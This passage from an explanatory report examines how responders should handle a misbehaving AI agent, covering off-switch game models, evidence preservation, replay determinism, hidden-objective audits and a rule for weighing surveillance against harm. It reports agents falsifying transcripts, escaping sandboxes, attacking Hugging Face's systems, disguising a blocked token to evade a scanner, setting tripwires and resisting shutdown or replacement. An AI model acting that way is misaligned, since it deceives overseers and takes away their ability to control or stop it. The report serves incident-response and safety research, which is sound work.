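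Counter-AI software would be less destructive. Vermeer considers programs that copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that tracks down copies and deletes them. The defenders could run their software on whole data centres, while the AI might have to use whatever computing power it could find. But no such tool exists yet. The software might lose to a less constrained opponent if humans controlled it tightly, but giving it enough freedom to win might create a second rogue AI.

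Vermeer thinks the software is more likely to work than the other two measures, but doubts that any of the three is a reliable solution. He recommends prevention, along with plans agreed with other countries before a crisis. He does not analyse local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, but thinks they would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets.

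One reason to shut an AI down early is that responders lose the less drastic options as it spreads. Knowing where the copies are is also very valuable, because responders can't use local measures without it.

### A reason to hide

A system that aims to finish its run has a reason to avoid detection if it expects any detected misbehaviour to end that run. Surveillance may create the same incentive, because the people watching may eventually shut the system down too. Immediate shutdown strengthens the incentive only if it makes being detected worse for the system than it would be under surveillance. Immediate shutdown can also weaken the incentive to stop at a small violation, because a system that has already done enough to be shut down loses nothing more by doing worse and gains nothing by alerting a human.

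OpenAI's July agents investigated the scorer and sometimes falsified their transcripts while trying to get past a grader. This is only indirect evidence about shutdown, because it isn't clear that agents would behave the same way to avoid being switched off.

The risk may be greatest during training. Perez describes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who found that a system that learns from rewards can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them. Only some training algorithms can be made safe against this. A developer that stops the runs it catches misbehaving and rewards the rest may be training the model to hide its misbehavior. The developer could reduce this risk by checking that interrupted runs don't have this effect on training.

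*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when a system would not disable its off switch. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose SalesGenie plans to send every customer a discount offer. It estimates an 80% chance that the offer would be worth 10 to its owners and a 20% chance that it would be worth −20. If it sends the offer without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for its owners to decide, and they switch it off only when the offer would be harmful, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it should wait.

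This reasoning depends on the owners making good decisions. If they make the wrong choice in a fraction *e* of cases, the value of waiting becomes 8 − 12*e*. When they are wrong more than one time in three, that value is less than 4, and SalesGenie would do better by bypassing them. If they switched it off every time, waiting would be worth nothing.

Let *U* be the value of the action to the human and *p*(*U*) the probability that the human allows it. The robot's incentive to wait is the average of *p*(*U*) × *U*, minus the larger of zero and the average of *U*. With a perfectly rational human, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, any chance of a human mistake gives it a reason not to wait.

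In this model, always shutting down is a problem because of false alarms. If operators shut the robot down only when something is wrong, it can infer that its action was harmful, so it has a reason to accept the decision. It can infer much less if they shut it down at every alert, including many mistaken ones. Operators could therefore weaken the robot's incentive to evade them by checking alerts quickly before acting, which favours a short period of surveillance. But if a system is already hiding, longer surveillance will probably reveal less, which favours stopping it sooner.

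### Designs that accept shutdown

The off-switch game suggests that developers should build systems that are uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this for cases where humans make mistakes. In its model, a robot that is certain about what people want will disable the switch.

Uncertainty about what people want may not be enough to make an AI accept shutdown if it knows things that they don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, SalesGenie might know that an alarming step was harmless but be unable to explain this to its owners. More communication never worsens the best result the AI and human can achieve together, but adding a limited amount can make the AI defer less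 often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot that is too uncertain about what the human wants does little useful work, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their game includes only one decision, and the human's response is the robot's only new information about the human's preferences. If the robot could learn these another way, it might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide whether to continue. Most importantly for responders, the design assumes that the robot already aims to do what is best for the human. A misbehaving system may not, so the design is more useful for preventing an incident than for handling one.

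Another approach is to make a system indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in simple grid games without favouring longer or shorter games. In one example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent usually presses it and collects both coins, while an ideally indifferent agent extends the game only half the time. Thorstad objects that the loss from giving up extra time could be much larger when that time is more valuable. Accepting the loss makes most sense where a failed shutdown would be very dangerous.

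Conitzer considers giving an AI the main goal of being shut down, building on earlier proposals by other researchers. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes. The inner sandbox would be weak enough for a dangerously capable AI to escape, and outside it would be an easy-to-use off switch. For example, the switch could be a website that triggers the shutdown when the AI visits it, so an AI that gained unrestricted internet access would use it to switch itself off. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible. An AI that couldn't reach the switch would pursue its secondary goal of helping people.

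His argument that this would prevent dangerous AI depends on strong assumptions. Designers have to anticipate every dangerous ability and make sure a weaker version of it is enough to reach the switch. They have to test an AI at that intermediate level before building a more capable one. The AI has to press the switch immediately, and people have to stop building stronger systems when it does.

The design could also make an incident worse. The AI might cause damage to get itself shut down, or create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. A policy of shutting down every misbehaving system would add to this problem, because an AI that wanted to be shut down could achieve that by misbehaving. Developers also can't yet be sure that a trained model will pursue the goal they give it.

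Even a successful shutdown would help only if people responded sensibly. Conitzer worries that developers would restart the AI and make the switch harder to reach, which would defeat the safeguard. OpenAI's agents had no such goal, but the company's failed restart in July suggests the worry is realistic.

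## Can a system be stopped without losing what there is to learn?

Often it can, because responders can pause the whole system first. Pausing stops the harm and keeps the system's memory intact, so they can copy that memory before shutting the system down and may be able to restart the copy later in a safer place. Responders still have to choose between shutdown and surveillance if they can't pause the whole system, or if they need something that no copy contains, such as the next message from an accomplice.

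### Pausing before ending

An agent is easier to pause than a human intruder. SalesGenie's model produces text only when the harness asks it for the next step. If the harness stops asking, the agent halts between two steps and nothing in its context changes. Programs that SalesGenie has already started would carry on, though, so responders have to freeze its machine as well. A stop that preserves the evidence could go like this:

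1. Cut off outside effects. Block the machine's outgoing traffic, suspend SalesGenie's accounts, and hold any queued emails and scheduled jobs.
2. Pause. Hold back the harness's next request and freeze the machine.
3. Save the machine's memory, including running programs and open connections, and then its disk.
4. Export the transcript, the harness settings, the exact model version, and the logs from Drive and the network.
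5. Seal the copies, so that any later change to them would show.
6. End the processes, cancel the credentials for good and rebuild the machine.

The first two steps limit the harm, and with the right tools they should take seconds. After that, the copying can take hours without giving SalesGenie more time to act.

OpenAI's responders did some of this in July. For example, they saved the Artifactory server's storage before replacing it. But they also ended the containers that agents had created and reinstalled the compromised machines, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone copied their memory first. It is now building tools to find and halt evaluation runs by workload, agent or task. These tools would be most useful for preserving evidence if they can freeze a run as well as end it.

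Sealing a record usually relies on a checksum, a short number computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, computing the checksum again gives a different number. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) recommends checksums and cryptographic signatures, along with a written record of who collected each item, who handled it and where it was stored. These precautions matter more when the suspect is an agent that edits its own records, as some of the July agents did. But a seal only reveals changes made after sealing, so if SalesGenie had already falsified its transcript, the checksum would match the false version.

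### The most perishable evidence first

Brezinski and Killalea wrote the guidelines in RFC 3227 for administrators whose computers somebody had broken into. Their main rule is to collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. On a typical computer, the contents of the processor come first, followed by the memory, the list of running programs and the network tables, then temporary files, then the disk, and finally logs stored on other machines and archived backups. They also advise collecting everything before analysing any of it, since the rest may decay while someone studies the first piece.

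For an AI agent, responders should also consider whether they could recreate a piece of evidence. The intermediate results on the model's servers vanish quickly, but engineers can recompute them. Responders should first save the memory of a script that SalesGenie wrote and left running, because nobody can recreate its contents.

Investigators have long disagreed about whether to cut the power to a running computer. Doing so leaves the disk as it was and gives an intruder's software no time to react. A normal shutdown changes files, and Brezinski and Killalea warn that an attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. But cutting the power erases the memory. If the disk is encrypted, the memory may also hold the only available copy of the key, and investigators could be unable to read the disk without it.

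The alternative is to collect evidence while the computer is running. But the program that collects it changes some of the memory it is meant to save, and an operating system controlled by an intruder can give the program false information. Brezinski and Killalea still recommend collecting evidence before shutting the computer down. They advise investigators to bring their own tools on media that the computer can't alter, and warn that even these may not show everything.

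Virtual machines remove much of the dilemma. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on a real one, and the software that runs it can freeze it and copy its memory without starting any program inside it. After the July incident, OpenAI began requiring virtual machines for the research containers its agents work in, to isolate the agents better. This should also make snapshots easier to take.

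A snapshot is reliable only if the agent hasn't reached the layer from which responders take it. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. The agents could have tampered with any snapshot of the sandbox taken from that machine, so responders would have needed to copy the entire virtual machine from the layer outside it.

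### When saving takes too long or gives a warning

Memory takes time to copy. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board had a container with 8 gigabytes of memory, and responders could copy one gigabyte a second, saving it all would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The wait does little harm if the containers are frozen, but if responders can't freeze them, the agents keep running during the copying.

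The victim of an attack is more likely to be in the second position. Hugging Face's compromised machines were also processing its users' datasets, and the agents directing them were out of its reach. A company in that situation can copy the memory of one or two machines and cut off the rest immediately. At the same speed, each copy takes 8 seconds. The company would lose some evidence, but if the intruder did much the same on every machine, most of the lost evidence would duplicate what had been copied.

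A pause can also act as a warning. Brezinski and Killalea point out that disconnecting a computer may set off a "deadman switch", a program that detects the loss of the network and wipes the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents set up related tripwires, which went off when an agent submitted its task and sent information about the scorer back to the message board after that agent had stopped running. The agents also built automatic monitors that posted alerts to the board about waves of container resets.

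The tripwires were for learning how the scorer worked, and nobody has reported that they destroyed anything. But they show that ending an agent's run can trigger a program the agent prepared earlier. Responders should freeze the run and the machine together, because if they end the run first and freeze the machine a minute later, that program has a minute to work. If several agents are in contact, responders should freeze all of them at once. Copies on machines that responders can't reach will notice that the others have stopped responding, whether those were paused or shut down, so a pause has little advantage over a shutdown against such copies.

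Responders can still gather information after they stop an agent. The script that agents installed on Hugging Face's workers fetched its commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and when it started on a new worker, it uploaded a file identifying that worker. After stopping the agents, Hugging Face could in principle have kept logging requests for the command file to find infected workers it had missed. This method suits simple programs that check for commands on a schedule, but a hidden copy of an agent would expect sensible replies and would probably soon notice that it wasn't getting any.

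### What a snapshot makes possible

SalesGenie's owners see only one sequence of events if they watch it after its odd query. With a snapshot from just before the query, they can restart it many times and change one thing at a time. Suppose they suspect the planted note in its memory file. They restart it 50 times with the note and 50 times without it, each time on a sealed machine with a fake strategy document. If SalesGenie tries to get the document in 45 of the runs with the note and 3 of the runs without it, the note is very probably the main cause. The owners could not have learned this by watching the original run, because they would have seen only what happened with the note in place.

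Experiments like this can help answer two questions that, according to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask after an incident: whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. OpenAI has run a simple test of the second question. It measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the plain instructions it uses for research models, and then with the harness and instructions of its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, the commercial setup could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its original level. These were new runs, so they didn't need a snapshot of the July agents, but a snapshot would have let OpenAI test the change on agents that had already found the message board.

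Restarting an agent that has misbehaved brings back all the concerns about containing it. But responders can choose when and on which machine to run it, and nothing it does needs to affect a real customer.

### Why a repeated run may go differently

Restarting an agent from the same state doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replays of cases in which a model had misbehaved, and cautions that the model might not repeat the misbehaviour every time, because of randomness and because the replay doesn't perfectly reconstruct the surroundings.

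Some of the randomness is deliberate. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software normally picks among the likely ones partly by chance. Operators can remove this randomness by saving and reusing the starting number for the random choices, or by always taking the highest-scoring token, but in practice the outputs still vary.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

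Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the changing order to the way servers group requests. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and it divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which changes with demand. SalesGenie's next word can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. Many engineers had blamed chips that do thousands of calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence, but the same calculation on the same chip gives an identical result a thousand times in a row.

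Such differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can decide which ranks higher, and the rest of the text may diverge. Some of the July transcripts were millions of tokens long. If rounding changed one token in a million, a repeat of a million-token run would have a 37% chance of staying identical to the end.

### What has changed since 2025

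Thinking Machines Lab also offered a remedy, which is to rewrite the basic calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but cut the amount of text a server could produce by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced the loss to about 34%. Its main rival, vLLM, also has a reproducible mode.

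Speed is still the main obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing reproducible output can force a whole batch through slower calculations and reduce the server's output by 56%. It suggests this may be why people mostly use reproducible modes for debugging and verification. Two newer methods avoid much of the slowdown. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, checks the requests that need to be reproducible, and redoes any part that doesn't match. Most fast calculations give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape, so *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape and keeps the fast versions for most operations.

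The existing reproducible modes also don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM and SGLang with two small models. With Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four reproducible set-ups matched on every comparison. With Gemma 3-4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test.

One of those tests closely resembles what an investigator would do to restart a model from a transcript. The researchers had a model write a response token by token, then gave a fresh copy of the software the same text all at once and compared the scores for the next token. With Gemma, vLLM's reproducible mode matched on 5 of 384 comparisons in one configuration and 192 in the other, and SGLang's matched on 5 and 3. A mismatch means the scores differed by at least one bit, which may not change the chosen token. But an investigator who restarts a long run from its text can't assume the model will continue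 as it did originally.

Qin and colleagues built their own software, whose outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also gave a machine-checked proof that, under certain assumptions, it produces the same results however requests are batched. It is still slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

To replay an incident reliably, the operator must have been using a reproducible mode when the agent misbehaved. Switching the mode on afterwards makes the reruns match one another, but they may not match the original. The operator also needs the same model, software settings and type of hardware, and every reply the agent received from its tools. High-risk tests seem the best place to accept the slowdown from this mode, since few people are waiting for the output.

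Repeating a run exactly is mainly useful for checking the saved transcript. If a reproducible run doesn't match its transcript, either someone has altered the transcript or some of the inputs are missing. To find out what SalesGenie did, its owners would do better to read the transcript than to repeat the run, and they would learn more about what it tends to do from 50 varied runs than from 50 identical ones.

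### Continuing in a replica

Responders who want to know what the original agent would have done next can resume it in a replica of its surroundings. SalesGenie would resume on what seems to be the same machine, with a fake Drive that still accepts its old password. It could keep looking for the strategy document without reaching a real one.

This is useful only while SalesGenie mistakes the replica for the real environment. Agents can tell the difference, as some did when they recognised a copy of Epoch's website. The restart also leaves clues: the clock may have jumped by several days, open connections will have closed, and colleagues may have stopped replying. Responders can reset the clock and write plausible replies, but they have to invent more as the run goes on, so the first few steps after the restart are likely to be the most informative.

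The replica would have to be far larger for a group of agents. To continue the July attack realistically, OpenAI would have needed to resume hundreds of agents together and imitate Hugging Face, the hosting company and the websites the agents were using. It would probably be more practical to give one agent a saved copy of the message board and resume it at a particular decision, such as whether to join the attack.

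The replica must also keep the agent from escaping. OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared package store, so a replica for them should have its own copy of every service and no connection to the originals.

### What the weights can reveal on their own

Even if nobody took a snapshot, the developer still has the weights. Investigators can give the model new tasks, measure its internal activity as it works, and compare it with versions saved earlier in training to see when a behaviour appeared. They can't recover what SalesGenie did last Tuesday, but they may learn whether the model has a persistent aim that explains it.

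*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find an aim planted in a model. The researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to admit that this was its aim. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it, because it had learned that reward models scored this highly. Four teams that didn't know the aim then had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

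Anthropic later tried the same kind of search with an AI investigator (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). A single investigation found the planted aim about 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the difference in access suggests that operators should preserve the training data along with the weights. The training data in the first experiment probably helped the three teams a great deal, because it included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. A government that captured a stray copy of a model, with no record of its training, would therefore have a harder job than the model's developer.

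Both experiments may make the search look easier than it would be after a real incident. Researchers had planted something to find, and a planted aim may leave clearer traces than one that emerges by accident. An audit can miss even a planted behaviour, as happened with the habit of inserting bugs in Anthropic's exercise.

### A model paused and brought back

At least once, OpenAI has stopped a model, studied it and restored it. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, it kept looking for ways around restrictions that had led earlier models to give up.

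In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the submission publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed.

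OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to build new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which had failed only because it timed out.

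After these replays, OpenAI restored limited access under monitoring. By July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. That is encouraging, but OpenAI is the only source for it, and a replay in which the model happens to behave well doesn't test the monitor. OpenAI had learned a good deal from the pause but didn't apply it everywhere. It left these safeguards off in the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

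The pause also couldn't undo what the model had already done outside. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other contestants had seen it and used the method in a series of record-breaking entries. That did no apparent harm, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a working attack.

### Locking a model away

OpenAI treated the prototype behind most of the July attack more severely. It encrypted the prototype's weights and barred researchers from using them, as OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28. It also removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The company stopped training and running models derived from the prototype, which might have inherited its behavior.

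A model that has been locked away could still be studied later, and OpenAI's report sets out conditions for re-enabling models, including a restricted environment and monitoring. In the meantime, outside investigators had no more access to the model than if it had been deleted. An operator that locks a model away could allow supervised experiments on a sealed machine, so that at least a few people can learn from it while the incident is still recent.

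In November 2025 Anthropic made a more general promise to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that scientists may want to study old models or compare them with new ones. Another was safety, because some Claude models had acted badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The third was model welfare, the possibility that a model has interests that matter morally. Anthropic considers this uncertain but thinks it justifies inexpensive precautions.

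The safety reason for preserving a model's weights depends on what the model is trying to protect. If it is trying to avoid permanent deletion, knowing that its weights will survive could make it less likely to resist shutdown. But in Palisade's tests, models that resisted seemed mostly to be prioritizing their task, which storing the weights would not complete. A snapshot from which operators could resume the run would do more to reduce that kind of resistance. The promise to preserve weights may also not cover an experimental model that only a few researchers used, such as OpenAI's prototype.

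Someone else may be able to use anything that responders preserve. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no safeguards, and an employee can restart it by mistake or against the rules. OpenAI found one more version still running on July 29, which shows how easily a company can lose count of its copies. Snapshots may also contain stolen passwords, customers' data and working attack programs. The July agents reused key material that earlier agents had left behind, so responders should store evidence where no agent can reach it. As Brezinski and Killalea advise for archives, very few people should have access to the weights, and any unauthorised access should be detectable.

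An operator could avoid these risks by deleting the weights, which makes sense if it can't store them securely and has little left to learn from them. Deletion is a poor choice when copies may exist elsewhere, because those copies would remain and defenders would lose the version they could safely use to test ways of detecting and stopping the copies.

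## How can the value of watching be weighed against the danger?

Some responders can't pause a misbehaving system, or they need something that no snapshot contains, so they have to decide how long to keep watching. A simple rule that can help is to continue only while another hour of watching is worth more than the harm it risks.

### The rule and its terms

Let *V′(t)* be the hourly value, after *t* hours, of information that responders can get only by watching. Let *λ* (the Greek letter lambda) be the chance per hour that the system does serious harm while it runs, and let *L* be the size of that harm, in the same units as the information. Responders should keep watching only while

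*V′(t)* > *λL*.

*V′* excludes anything responders could learn from saved logs, the weights or a snapshot, and it has to allow for events the monitors miss. It usually falls over time because watchers tend to learn the obvious things first.

*λ* is a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. This definition comes from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI. At 0.5% an hour, the risk accumulates to about a 4.9% chance of serious harm over ten hours of watching.

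*L* should include harm to everyone, not only to the operator. But it should include only harm that stopping the system would prevent. If hidden copies will do the same damage anyway, that damage is no reason to stop the copy under surveillance.

Stopping a harmless system also loses useful work. If *q* is the chance that the system is harmless and *S* is the value of an hour of its work, responders should keep watching while *V′(t)* + *qS* > *λL*. One-off tasks, such as sorting out half-finished orders, don't affect this comparison if responders will have to do them no matter when they stop the system. They matter only if another hour of watching might show that there is no need to stop, and *V′* already includes that possibility.

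### An example with invented figures

Suppose SalesGenie has a 0.5% chance of doing serious harm in any hour, and the harm would cost its owners and others 10,000. Then *λL* is 50 an hour. Suppose also that watching is worth 60 an hour at first, and that this rate, *V′*, halves every hour. Ignoring the value of SalesGenie's work, the owners should watch until *V′* drops to 50, which takes about 16 minutes.

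Even stopping at the best time gains them very little. In those 16 minutes they learn information worth about 14.4 and accept about 13.2 in expected harm, for a net gain of about 1.3. If they watch for eight hours instead, they lose about 314. With figures like these, watching for too long is a much worse mistake than stopping too soon.

Counting the value of SalesGenie's work changes the answer somewhat. If there is a 90% chance that it is harmless and its work is worth 20 an hour, keeping it running is worth an extra 18 an hour, and the owners should watch for about 54 minutes.

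Snapshots and isolation change the answer far more. If a snapshot would preserve 80% of the information, only 20% depends on watching. *V′* then starts at 12 an hour, well below the *λL* of 50, so the owners should stop SalesGenie at once. If isolating it would also cut *λ* tenfold, *λL* falls to 5, and watching is worthwhile for about 1.3 hours.

| What the owners can do | Best time to keep watching | Information gained minus expected harm |
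|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 minutes | 1 |
| Take a snapshot | None | 69 |
| Isolate SalesGenie | 3.6 hours | 61 |
| Both | 1.3 hours | 73 |

The table is based on the assumptions that the snapshot has no drawbacks and that SalesGenie reveals as much in isolation as outside it. If the owners are looking for hidden copies, isolation could cut off the contacts they hope to see, lowering *V′* as well as *λ*.

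*Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats* (Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) derives a similar rule for network intruders. It models an attacker who moves between real machines and decoys. The defender learns about the attacker only on the decoys and suffers damage only on the real machines. The defender should watch an attacker on a decoy until there is nothing left to learn, and should eject an attacker on a real machine once the expected damage outweighs the expected value of future surveillance. The decision depends on how much the defender can still learn, so the effort already spent on watching is no reason to continue.

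The model assumes that the defender can eject the attacker at any moment and that the attacker can't tell a decoy from a real machine. Neither assumption is safe for a capable AI agent, since some of the agents in the Epoch AI tests recognised a copy of the website. Even in simulation, the rule ejected the attacker close to the best moment in only three of five attacks, because it does best only on average.

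### What an hour of information is worth

*V′* is the hardest term to put a number on. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing. Even interesting information therefore has no value to a decision-maker who would make the same choice without it.

Suppose SalesGenie's owners have to decide whether to put it back to work after the incident. They think there is an 80% chance that it is sound, in which case its future work is worth 100, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it again would do harm worth 1,000. Putting it back would lose 120 on average, so they would retire it and get nothing. If they could find out first, they would put it back only if it was sound, for an average gain of 80, so a definite answer is worth 80. An hour of watching that has a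 one in ten chance of producing that answer is worth 8, or nothing if the transcript already gives the answer.

That is far below the 60 an hour in the earlier example. One company's decision about one agent will rarely justify much danger. A higher figure needs a bigger payoff, such as finding hidden copies or fixing a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use.

When watching a system helps prevent later harm, responders may not need to judge how severe that harm would be. Gan models a case in which an AI company pauses development to do safety research but keeps its current system running. Each month of pause reduces all later danger by a fraction *m*, but exposes the world to the current system's hazard, *w*. If *A* is the total hazard still ahead, the net reduction in hazard per month is *mA* − *w*. Both terms measure the chance of the same catastrophe, so Gan can compare them without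 deciding how bad it would be.

The same simplification works for SalesGenie if the later harm would be about as bad as the harm risked now. *L* then cancels out, and the owners should watch only while an hour of watching reduces the chance of a later incident by more than *λ*. The earlier example made a strong assumption when it valued the information at 60 an hour. With *L* at 10,000, each hour of watching would have to cut the chance of an equally bad later incident by 0.6 percentage points, which is 3% of the total if that chance starts at 20%.

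### Two losses that nobody can undo

Responders should also consider what they can reverse later. The classic analysis is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), an economics paper on decisions about developing natural land. Its main idea is quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value arises only when the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

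Suppose a valley would bring in 10 if its owner developed it now. Later, the development will either bring in another 100, with a probability of 60%, or cost 80. Developing now is worth 10 + 60 − 32 = 38 on average. If the owner waits to find out and develops only after good news, the average is 60. An owner who forgot that the news was coming would value waiting at only 28 and would develop now by mistake. The difference between 60 and 28, which is 32, is the quasi-option value. Waiting isn't always better, even with this value included. If developing early brought in 40 instead of 10, developing now would be worth 68 on average, and it would be right to go ahead despite the risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this point in *Quasi-Option Value* because critics had confused the extra value of waiting, which is never negative, with its net benefit, which can be.

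People on both sides of the shutdown decision can appeal to irreversibility. Shutdown permanently destroys volatile state, but an escape during surveillance may also be impossible to undo. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2018) describes a precautionary principle of paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. Surveillance doesn't freeze the status quo because the system keeps acting, and shutdown changes it too. Pausing the system comes closest, which is another reason to try that first.

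If a pause isn't possible, the danger of escape usually matters more than the loss of evidence when responders have good records or a snapshot, because they can restart the system later, which makes shutting it down mostly reversible. The loss of evidence matters more when the system is on a sealed machine and nobody has saved its state, but only until someone does.

The balance also changes if copies of the system have already escaped, because shutting down the visible copy can't undo the escape. Watching that copy is then worthwhile only if the others spread slowly enough for watchers to catch up with them, as in the earlier example of ten copies.

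Fisher and Hanemann also explain when the argument for delay no longer holds. In Arrow and Fisher's analysis, people learn more about the valley whether or not anyone develops it. If they can learn only by developing it, the case for developing at least a little is stronger. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. But biologists can study a valley's plants without anyone building on it, and Fisher and Hanemann think that such independent learning is often more relevant.

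Running a misbehaving system is dangerous, so responders should ask whether they need to run it to learn what they want to know, and for how long. Most of what people wanted to know about the July attack was in stored transcripts. The location of a hidden copy may not be in any record, but responders might need only one message to find it.

### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows *λ* for a real incident, and a small error in estimating it can change the decision. In the SalesGenie example without a snapshot or isolation, the owners should watch for 2.6 hours if *λ* is 0.1%, and not at all if it is 0.6% or more. To be 95% confident that *λ* was below 0.6%, they would need about 500 hours of operation under similar conditions with no serious harm. Owners rarely have that much data during an incident, and the published cases are too few and too varied to make up for it.

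The hazard *λ* can also jump. Suppose SalesGenie's hazard is only 0.1% an hour, but each hour it has a 10% chance of finding a password that would raise the hazard to 5%. If the owners wouldn't notice it finding the password, they should stop after a little over half an hour, because the chance that it has already found it keeps growing. If they would notice at once and could shut it down immediately, they could watch for the full 2.6 hours. How long responders should watch therefore depends on how reliable their monitoring is, and they should recalculate it whenever the system gains a credential, reaches a new machine or makes a new contact.

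A deceptive system can influence these estimates. Perez notes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas an AI agent can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. It may persuade watchers that *λ* is low by behaving well for an hour, or that *V′* is still high by hinting at an accomplice. Responders can partly protect themselves by basing *λ* on what the system could do with its current access rather than on what it seems to want. They can also set a time limit before they start watching and require someone outside the team to approve any extension.

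The rule gives no useful guidance if *L* has no upper limit, as might be true of a permanent loss of control. Any hazard above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs information of any finite value, so responders would always have to shut the system down at once. By the same reasoning, nobody should have started the system, since no capable AI system has a hazard of exactly zero. If the information might prevent an equally unlimited loss later, both sides of the comparison are infinite and the rule cannot rank them.

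According to Perez, Benavoli and colleagues proved that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties can't express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The designer has to give the command absolute priority instead. Operators could adopt a similar rule and shut a system down whenever it shows certain abilities or reaches certain machines, without weighing the danger against the value of watching.

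A less absolute alternative is to cap the hazard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested as an example that no company should create more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe in a month, as judged by outside assessors. If the 0.5% an hour in the SalesGenie example were a risk of that kind, two hours of watching would reach the monthly limit. With a cap, nobody has to assign a value to catastrophe. But the assessors would still have to estimate the hazard, and a deceptive system could mislead them.

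### Who learns and who gets hurt

So far *L* has included harm to everyone, but an operator might count only its own share. If SalesGenie's owners would bear a tenth of the damage, they would put *λL* at 5 instead of 50 and watch for 3.6 hours instead of 16 minutes. By their own count they would come out about 61 ahead. But other people would bear about 161 in expected harm, so everyone together would be about 100 worse off.

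In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about the dangers of a new technology as companies adopt it. They find that companies adopt it inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage they cause. In July, OpenAI gained much of the knowledge, while Hugging Face suffered much of the harm.

The mismatch can also lead to stopping too soon. Other developers learned from the July transcripts too, and an operator that ignores this benefit will set *V′* too low. Someone who orders a shutdown may also not bear the losses it causes. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company and its customers lost the service. Perez therefore wants rules about stopping AI to account for the risk of stopping too much as well as too little.

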